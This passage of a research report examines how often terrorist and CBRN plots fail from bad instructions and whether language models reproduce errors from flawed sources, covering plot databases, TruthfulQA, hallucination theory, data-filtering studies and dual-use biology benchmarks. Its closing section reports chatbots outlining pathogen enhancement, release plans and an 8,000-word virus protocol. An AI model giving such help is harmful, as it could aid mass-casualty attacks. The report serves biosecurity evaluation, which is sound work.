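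The databases that researchers have built since give wildly different success rates, mainly because they count different things.

| Dataset | What it counts | What qualifies as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2017 | 181,691 incidents | The attack has a tangible effect | Roughly 90% |
| START's US plots, 1993–2017 | 121 jihadist plots | The planned physical act takes place, whatever the toll | 12% fully, 21% at least partly |
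| Chemical and biological perpetrators | 163 people and groups | The perpetrator releases an agent at least once, with measurable consequences | 60% |
| CBRN events, 1990–2024 | 593 attacks, attempts and plots | The plotter attacks or attempts to | 48% |

Gary LaFree's consortium at the University of Maryland, START, maintains the Global Terrorism Database. The database's codebook defines success by an attack's tangible effects, so a bomb that explodes is a success even if it misses its target or kills nobody. The database includes attempts only if the attackers had set out to carry them out. A plotter who spends a year following a useless recipe and never leaves home doesn't appear in it, which explains much of why terrorists look so competent there. The database also has few records of unconventional weapons. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek such weapons, finds only 433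 incidents that used CBRN technology, or 0.24% of the total.

START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) follows plots from an earlier stage and gives almost the opposite impression. Of the 121 plots it covers, 15 were completely successful and ten more had some element of success. Outsiders completely or partly foiled 82%. Far-right plotters generally seem to do no better, since *What Went Wrong* (2025), a comparison of far-right plots in the United States, also starts from the observation that terrorism plots fail more often than they succeed.

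START calls a plot "foiled" if someone else stopped it and "failed" if it went wrong because of something the plotters did, and one plot can be both. Only 16 of the 121 plots involved a failure. Six of these failed completely, three had elements of success, and outsiders also intervened in the other seven. The count is less useful for judging bad instructions because "failed" covers both mechanical mistakes, such as building a bomb that doesn't work, and changes of intention. A mechanical mistake could also come from either wrong information or poor execution.

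If outsiders foiled 82% of the plots at least in part, about 22 ran without interference. Of these, fifteen succeeded, six failed, and one partly succeeded. So roughly a third of the uninterrupted plots went at least partly wrong for internal reasons, compared with 13% of all plots. But the 22 are not a fair sample, because START found more successful armed assaults and more foiled bombings, and a shooting needs far less technical instruction than a bomb.

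The CBRN datasets are closer to what most of the debunked manuals cover. START's original collection, *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors* (POICN), includes ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". When NDU Press (2018) broke the collection down by type of weapon, it contained 517 events. Chemical agents appeared in 400 events, biological agents in 107, radiological material in 55 and nuclear material in 18. Some events involved more than one type.

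Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the updated version, which has 593 events, 284 of them attacks or attempted attacks. Binder gives a "success" percentage for each ideology, calculated by dividing the number of attacks by the number of events, so it is not evidence of whether the weapons worked. Anti-abortion extremists, with 22 attacks in 22 events, have a success rate of 100%, while the far right, with two in 22, has a rate of 9%. The casualty counts are more informative. The agent is known to have killed someone in 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23%, and to have injured someone in 159. In another 28 attacks, the number of people it killed could not be determined.

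*Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) reports a still higher success rate, but it counts perpetrators instead of events. Of 163 people and groups with well-documented cases, 97 had used an agent. The rate was 69% for those who pursued chemical weapons and 25% for those who pursued biological ones, although about two-thirds of the biological group at least possessed a weapon of some kind. The study recorded only each perpetrator's best result, so someone who failed nine times with a bad recipe and succeeded on the tenth try would count as a success.

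The researchers were surprised by the result and thought it might prompt scholars to reconsider how hard these weapons are to acquire and use. That seems right for crude weapons, since perpetrators most often delivered chemicals by tampering with food, drink or consumer products. The argument is less persuasive for weapons capable of mass killing, because more than 90% of the perpetrators caused fewer than five deaths.

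Simple methods may also explain why people working alone or in small cells do comparatively well. In START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, which covers 458 cases, 51% of events involving lone actors and small cells ended in an attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations. Lauren Pinson, who presented the figures, said that lone actors' attacks used less sophisticated weapons and delivery methods. The comparison can't show that lone actors and small cells had better instructions.

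Formal education seems to matter less than one might expect. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose attacks each killed five or more people, killing 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. This means that some methods are simple enough for people without training to kill with them. It doesn't show that novices usually succeed, because the 12 are among the deadliest of 541 recorded individuals.

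### What the records leave out

Databases rarely record plots that people abandoned. Binder knows of only 32 among the 593 events. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A couple in Derby, England, for example, dropped a ricin plan in 2016 and turned to a bomb. In 2017, a cell in Sydney that took direction from an Islamic State controller in Syria gave up a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped. Binder thinks failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful ones do. Binder also calls for research into why people abandon plots, and instructions that didn't work are an obvious possible reason.

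A hypothetical example shows how much unrecorded failures could distort the public record. Suppose 100 people start plots. Sixty follow instructions that can't work and give up, police arrest 30, and 10 attack, of whom four fail through poor execution. If the 60 never come to light, the public record contains 34 failures, with detection accounting for 88% of them and wrong information for none. With the 60 included, there were 94 failures, and wrong information caused 64% of them.

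In Ackerman and colleagues' data, police intervention was the main reason that unsuccessful perpetrators failed, but they warned that this might be because voluntarily abandoned plots tend not to come to light. The same bias inflates success rates, since attacks that happen are the most likely to be reported. *Countering Terrorism*, a book that draws on an original dataset of jihadist attacks and plots, describes the attacks that the public hears about as the "tip of the iceberg".

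Early arrests also make it hard to judge the quality of the instructions. Of the 114 American plots for which START could establish the stage of discovery, investigators learned of 61 when the plotters were still communicating their intent. Thirteen of these ended at that stage, and another 21 ended while the plotters were trying to acquire the means, too early to show whether their weapons would have worked. The authorities let 12 more run to the final stage, mostly in operations where undercover officers supplied inert weapons. The failure of those weapons doesn't show what the plotters could have built themselves.

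Analysts disagree about whether such people were dangerous at all. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted 60 Islamist plots against the United States since September 11 and credited the authorities with thwarting 53 of them long before the public was in danger. Dahl notes that organisations that study federal terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many plots it foiled. If they're right, some of the foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway, perhaps because the plotters didn't know what they were doing.

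Trials make competence harder to judge because each side has an interest in how it is described, as in the British ricin case. Prosecutors who want a long sentence emphasise how close a device came to working, and a defendant may claim that it was a hoax or was never meant to kill. The Boston prosecutors had a different reason to stress sophistication, which was that it supported their argument that the brothers might have had help. Police and intelligence agencies may prefer not to say publicly what was wrong with a device.

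The records also overrepresent the United States. About 35% of the individuals in Binder's database operated there, probably because American courts are unusually open. Much of the information comes from newspapers, which often depend on what officials choose to tell them. The databases also have large gaps in the information that would help here. The educational background of 393 of the 541 individuals is unknown, and data on their previous experience with the agents is similarly patchy.

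### How many failures were due to bad information

No published dataset gives the share of failed plots that bad instructions caused. POICN has a code for plotters who failed to achieve a viable weapon. This is closer to the question than START's "failed", but poor execution or a lack of materials might equally explain such a failure.

The American data do limit how many of the recorded plots bad instructions could have spoiled. Of the 121 plots, 106 fell short of complete success, and only 16 of those involved a failure by the plotters themselves. Even if wrong information had caused all 16 failures, it would explain only 15% of the 106. The true share is presumably lower, because the 16 include changes of mind and ordinary clumsiness. It would be slightly higher if bad advice on avoiding the police led to some of the arrests in the foiled plots, as RANE suggested. The data cover only jihadist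 plots that became public in one country, nearly half of which involved explosives and almost a third armed assaults. They don't include people who tried a recipe in private, got nothing and stopped.

To attribute a single failure to bad information, investigators would need the text the plotter used, evidence of how closely the plotter followed it, and a test of whether a competent person could make it work. In the ricin case, Porton Down's scientists had the recipe and tested it, but Bourgass may never have finished following it. For most of the other plots, the public doesn't know which text the plotters read.

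## What models learn from sources that are wrong or copied

The effect of bad sources is easier to study in language models than in people planning attacks, because researchers can choose the training text. They can mix true and false statements in known proportions, or remove one kind of document, and then test the resulting model. Most of this work uses harmless subjects such as superstitions, chess and invented facts, so it applies to attack manuals only by analogy.

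### Popular mistakes

The idea that best explains why a model might repeat folklore is the *imitative falsehood*, which *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defined as a false answer that has a high likelihood in the model's training text. Other errors happen because a model hasn't learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3, a model from 2020, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, about a tenth of the right answer. Better training should fix errors of that kind, but it could make imitative falsehoods more common, since a model that predicts human writing more closely will also reproduce popular mistakes more closely.

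To test this, they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. They tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could therefore pass by replying "No comment", so they also scored whether each answer was informative.

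The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. The model's answers were both false and informative 42% of the time, so practically all of its false answers contained a definite claim, as folklore does.

Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

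Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions because they were hard for GPT-3, so odd wording might have caused the large models' wrong answers. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. The researchers also tested a second family of models, which they hadn't used to choose the questions, and again the larger models did worse on the original questions. This is good evidence that the models of 2021 imitated popular mistakes, although the researchers couldn't rule out subtler weaknesses. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classes the result as unwanted imitation.

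The trend with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even models with no training beyond pretraining seem to improve with size. The creators thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human performance. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a May 2026 results table, lists scores between 73 and 82 for five models.

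*Gaming TruthfulQA* reports that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Models probably weren't exploiting this flaw, because they scored about the same on a version that the benchmark's creators later wrote to avoid it. *TriEval* (2026) tested a few small models on 30 TruthfulQA questions and found that they failed most often on widely repeated cultural myths.

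Better scores on TruthfulQA may not carry over to attack manuals. Developers attribute part of the improvement to post-training, the stage after pretraining, where they can most easily correct mistakes that somebody recognises. Plenty of websites explain that a broken mirror doesn't bring bad luck, but few specialists have published corrections of attack manuals, and an ordinary rater would probably not spot a faulty instruction. Lin and colleagues warned that a model could do well on their test and still be untruthful in a specialised domain.

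### Rewards for guessing

A model can also make mistakes that appear in none of its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers train and grade models makes such mistakes likely.

Their argument about pretraining is mathematical. It compares two tasks: generating statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that generated very few errors would therefore also be a good judge. Conversely, where it is hard to tell valid statements from invalid ones, a model will generate errors. Leaving aside two correction terms that are usually small after pretraining, they prove that:

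*error rate when generating* ≥ 2 × *error rate when judging*

This holds even if every statement in the training text is true. Real training text contains falsehoods, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a model tell true from false. For these facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday.

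This gives folklore an advantage, because people have copied some wrong instructions many times, giving a model many chances to learn them, while a correct detail may appear in only one specialist paper. However, the theorem concerns arbitrary facts, and much of chemistry and engineering isn't arbitrary. A model that has learned the underlying principles might get a detail right even if the detail appeared once or never.

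Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) compares this to a multiple-choice exam where a blank answer is sure to get zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

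They propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer, and setting a matching penalty for mistakes. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 − (0.4 × 9) = −3 points on average by guessing, so it would do better to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

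Long instructions give a model many opportunities to guess, because it may invent any detail it is missing. Researchers should be able to distinguish these inventions from folklore. When Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A mistake that a model learned from its training text should recur more consistently, and other models trained on the same pages should tend to share it.

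Kalai and colleagues recognise copied errors as a separate cause, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". They don't analyse it formally, and they note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Models that beat their sources

Some evidence that models can be more accurate than their sources comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in records of human games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, and another only from games between players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

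The model assigns a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as its probability indicates, so it reproduces the blunders of the players it learned from along with their good moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, such a model can't outperform the best of those players. At a temperature close to 0, the model nearly always plays the most likely move, which works like a majority vote among the players. If they blunder in different ways, the good move usually gets the most votes.

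As the theory predicts, the chess models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass its sources at all. The researchers attribute this to its less diverse training games, since a vote needs diverse voters.

### Votes among copies

A majority vote among sources removes errors only if the errors are uncorrelated. Errors are *correlated* when many sources make the same mistake, usually because they copied one another.

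Suppose five independent sources each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. The chance that exactly three of them are right is 34.6%, the chance that four are is 25.9%, and the chance that all five are is 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. Now suppose three of the five are copies of one text. Those three always agree, so they always form the majority, which is then right only as often as the copied text, 60% of the time.

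| Sources | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 independent | 60% | 68% |
| 5, of which 2 are copies of one text | 60% | 65% |
| 5, of which 3 are copies of one text | 60% | 60% |
| 25 independent | 60% | 85% |
| 5 independent | 40% | 32% |
| 25 independent | 40% | 15% |

If each source is more likely to be wrong than right, taking a vote among independent sources is less accurate than relying on one, and adding more of them lowers accuracy further. Copies add nothing, whether sources are usually right or usually wrong, because a thousand copies of one text are right as often as the original.

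Some attack manuals contain recipes that appear in several languages but go back to a handful of older books. On those subjects, a model's most likely answer may be something one author made up. Developers remove duplicates from training text, which should reduce the extra influence of copied recipes, but translations and reworded copies probably remain.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most sources are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made random errors. A model trained on 100 of these experts still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, because the errors were scattered and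 the right answer was usually the most common. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

Copying can undo this advantage. Suppose 100 documents address the same detail, of which 20 are right and 80 are wrong in 80 different ways. The right answer is by far the most common, because each wrong answer appears only once. If 30 of the 80 had copied the same mistake, that mistake would outnumber the right answer 30 to 20. So a model can be right when most of its sources are wrong, provided that no single mistake is more common than the right answer. Manuals that draw on the same earlier texts may well share such a mistake.

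### Learning from people who know

Abreu and colleagues accept that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so a majority vote will not always give the right answer. But a model can still do well if experts write more than other people about what they know. They call this *skill selection*.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. One writer is right about chemistry 90% of the time and about law 30% of the time, and another has the opposite record, so each is right 60% of the time across both subjects. If each writes nine-tenths of the statements about the subject they know better, 84% of all the statements will be true, and a model that reproduced this text would be more accurate than either writer. If each instead writes nine-tenths of the statements about the subject they know less well, only 36% will be true.

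Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert only 1% or 10% of the facts, and varied how closely the experts kept to their own fields. The model was highly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew.

This seems the best theoretical reason to expect sound instructions. Attack plans draw on ordinary science and engineering, where specialists write most of the detailed text. Sound instructions are less likely for the parts specific to attacks. People who know those parts well often have good reason to keep quiet, so amateurs probably write a larger share of the public text. A model might therefore be accurate about the science behind a plan but unreliable about how to apply it.

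A model could also combine facts from separate sources, which Abreu and colleagues call *skill generalization*. If one document gives the capital of a country and another gives the mayor of that city, a model may be able to name the mayor of the country's capital. In principle, a model could use general science in the same way to correctly answer a question that every manual gets wrong.

Skill selection depends only on who writes more, so it doesn't require a model to judge which sources are reliable. A model might also learn that some kinds of document are more trustworthy than others, but Abreu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this happens. Their experts all wrote sentences from the same templates, so a text's style couldn't have revealed how much its author knew.

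### What happens when developers remove the documents

If harmful know-how comes from particular documents, a model trained without them should lack it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. They used a language model to draw up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, including scientific papers. The list contained about 6,000 terms, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining.

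They then tested the models on questions about biology that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need to know but isn't dangerous in itself. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the standard four-option test, so they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model never saw the options side by side.

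In that second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though their general knowledge seemed unaffected. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A chatbot that searches the web might make up for gaps in its training this way.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a program that scores each document for harmfulness, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so its margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points.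 Its scores on harmless subjects didn't drop significantly.

Two-thirds of the margin therefore remained. The classifier may have missed some harmful documents, or much of the relevant knowledge may be in ordinary scientific text that it correctly kept. The much broader filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a larger effect, which fits the second explanation, but the two teams used different models, data and tests. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to define a harmful document. One of their classifiers did best on sample documents they had generated, but adding it to the filter for the real training text slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons.

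Models can also learn from fragments of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2, a model from 2019, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant words and passages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Removing only words and passages reduced the model's grasp of medical text to what an unfiltered model would achieve with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

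This makes it harder to tell which documents a model's harmful know-how came from. Useful facts may be spread over millions of pages that nobody would consider dangerous, and a filter that removed only attack manuals would probably leave most of the science in place.

The effect of filtering also grows with model size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that greater size didn't make up for missing specialist data in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. As models grew, those trained on unfiltered data got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that gain, although they improved just as much on other proteins.

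### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the problem of bad manuals. They taught a model false biology, hoping this would suppress its knowledge more effectively than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive documents in two ways. One set contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They then mixed the false documents into the last part of pretraining.

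The researchers found no convincing evidence that adding the false documents worked better than filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' test scores. The documents couldn't have taught the models correct biology, so the researchers suspected that they had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They also thought the errors were too unsystematic to give the models coherent false beliefs. An earlier, smaller test by Anthropic had succeeded.

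Folklore may harm a model more than these false documents did, because copyists repeat the same error. The rewriting produced unrelated errors in different documents, and a majority vote tends to cancel errors of that kind. To test the effect of copying, researchers would have to insert one false claim into many documents and compare the result with that of a training set containing the same number of unrelated errors.

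The test also measured how often the models chose the right answer, but not whether their wrong answers matched the false claims in the documents. The filtering experiments have the same limitation, because they count the correct answers a model loses. None of them separates the effect of attack manuals from that of scientific papers, so the manuals could be contributing anything from useful knowledge to pure error.

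No public experiment has yet traced a harmful answer to a flawed manual. The most direct experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the manuals in its training data and one without, and have specialists check whether the manuals' known mistakes appear only in the first model's answers. The models would have to be good enough to write complete instructions, which would make the experiment expensive, and whoever ran it might decide not to publish the results.

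## How correct models are when experts and benchmarks test them

Theory does not settle whether a model trained on both manuals and scientific papers will repeat the manuals' mistakes, but testers can check more directly by asking models questions and grading the answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions, usually with an answer key that specialists agreed on beforehand. In expert grading, specialists read whole answers and judge whether they are correct and complete. Benchmarks are easier to repeat and compare, but most ask for a short answer or a choice between statements, whereas someone planning an attack would want a complete procedure.

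### Tests with answer keys

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory work with viruses, especially experiments that have gone wrong. Each describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. Test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. An earlier leading model had scored 43.8%. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the gap between that earlier model and the experts informative, but advises readers to keep the limitations of benchmarks in mind.

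All-or-nothing marking is one such limitation, because it understates what test-takers know. If every question had six statements and test-takers judged each one independently, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean they judged about 78% of the statements correctly, and the model's 55.8% would mean about 91%. At that rate, the model would get a procedure that depended on 20 such statements entirely right about one time in seven. But the questions are deliberately hard, so a model should do better on the ordinary steps that make up most of a real procedure.

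OpenAI reports three tests of practical laboratory knowledge besides VCT. The table gives the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, except in the third row, which gives the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Questions | Expert score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
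| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For ProtocolQA, the research organisation FutureHouse put glaring errors into well-known published procedures. Each question describes what happened when somebody followed the altered version and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic, and 19 scientists with doctorates set the expert score. TroubleshootingBench works similarly, but its procedures come from scientists' own laboratory work and aren't available online. GPT-6 Astra trailed strong experts on the published procedures and beat them on the unpublished ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it had only memorised the literature. The comparison is loose because a different, smaller group of 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench.

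In the tacit-knowledge test, the experts' most common answer was right on 80% of the questions. A model that had learned those answers perfectly would still have got the other 20% wrong.

Refusals complicate all these scores. On the third test, 63.3% is 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting the 16 refusals as correct gives 90%, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio prefers to leave out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Leaving them out can inflate the score of a model that refuses most of a test. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the only two models that scored higher on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test had refused many of the questions. One of them, Claude Opus 4, had refused over 90%, so its score covered only the few questions it answered, which may have been easier.

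That test covers laboratory work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it and 52.0% on VCT, and outscored every expert on both. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that OpenAI's next flagship model also outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The experts often answered only some of the questions, usually in their own specialities, which if anything should have helped them.

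The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, keeps its test questions private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', or roughly 61%, and models' chemistry scores were catching up quickly. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. The institute also found that models could retrieve the pieces they needed for a routine genetic design task but struggled to complete it, for example because they put the pieces in the wrong order.

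RAND has both written such tests and studied how to interpret them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked 11 models knowledge questions and had them write procedures for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both long since overtaken, scored highest. The researchers concluded that a model can provide "relevant instructions", a weaker claim than saying the instructions would work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative about current models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory,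 matter more for real risks.

Scores from different developers are hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' documents against a list of details readers need about each test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Some developers also used different versions of the same benchmark. Later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranked Beam first of 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 61%, but OpenAI reports SecureBio scores of about 66% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of the same name. Differences in the treatment of refusals or the choice of questions could explain the gap. All 13 models in the Beam comparison scored at least 48.3%, well above the 31% that SecureBio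 sets as the threshold for beating the median expert, so even if the rankings are unreliable, the conclusion that models outscore specialists still holds.

### Why guessing matters

Like most benchmarks, VCT gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so its scores don't show how often a model makes something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

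A high rate of inventing missing details would matter a good deal in a long set of instructions. Suppose a procedure needs 20 details and the model knows 18 of them. If it invented each missing detail 60% of the time, it would give at least one invented detail in 84% of cases. If it did so only 5% of the time, it would give one in about 10% of cases, and in the rest the reader could see what was missing. Both rates are hypothetical, and a model writing a procedure may be less likely to admit a gap than one answering a single factual question.

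### What experts made of longer answers

The UK institute has the best evidence that models can write a whole procedure correctly. It asks models for detailed instructions for biological work with both peaceful and harmful uses, and scores the instructions for feasibility on a ten-point scale. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Models first passed five in late 2024, and scientists then carried out selected procedures in a laboratory to check that they were feasible. A laboratory test is stronger evidence than a specialist's opinion, which is also why Porton Down's experiment was the best evidence about the ricin recipe. The institute doesn't publish the tasks or say how many procedures the scientists tried.

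Three of SecureBio's own specialists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They found its scientific reasoning "impressively nuanced", and its answers were consistently accurate in subjects where it seldom refused. It proposed one series of experiments that largely matched a real study that had not yet been published. But its refusals kept two of the three from finding out how much it knew about their own fields. SecureBio thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with tasks open to misuse, although the experts still had to make up for its limited judgement.

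An answer can also earn high marks while its practical value remains uncertain. On one SecureBio design task related to misuse, a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusal training produced the first answer to earn full credit on both criteria, but the experts who reviewed it questioned its efficiency and reliability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a more demanding exercise, in which teams submitted reports written with Claude Mythos 5.2. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as relying on papers with only shallow relevance. It also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were, so the teams were presumably attempting something harder than a known procedure. Graders still estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working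 days.

### The New York Times transcripts

These assessments come from companies, their contractors and a government, and outsiders rarely see the models' answers. In April 2026, the New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the paper's reporters.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. He said it explained how to make a notorious pathogen more dangerous and then laid out a plan for releasing it, including answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

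Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The topics included threats to livestock, a toxin for use on rodents and ways of dispersing biological material. Esvelt withheld other conversations because he considered them too dangerous to share.

The conversation most relevant to accuracy came from a scientist in the American Midwest, who asked the newspaper not to name him. He had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for a step-by-step protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic. It produced 8,000 words. The scientist said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. An answer with mistakes could still help if none of them was critical, or if the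 reader knew enough to correct them. It's unclear from the article which he meant, and for a novice the difference could decide whether the protocol worked.

The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, said the answers with logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Other experts pointed to published research, including the finding that ChatGPT had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Hanke and Kuhn were judging whether the plans were plausible and whom they might help, and the newspaper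 doesn't report that any of the seven checked a protocol line by line.

Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions, and compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But Palacios worried about what experienced people could do with AI.

All three companies said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations to be public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. OpenAI said an answer about dispersal did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's rodent toxin for use on people. Alexandra Sanderford,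 a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed and distinguished between "producing plausible-sounding text and giving someone what they'd need to act". She said Anthropic had chosen to refuse biological questions aggressively, even if that meant refusing some harmless ones.

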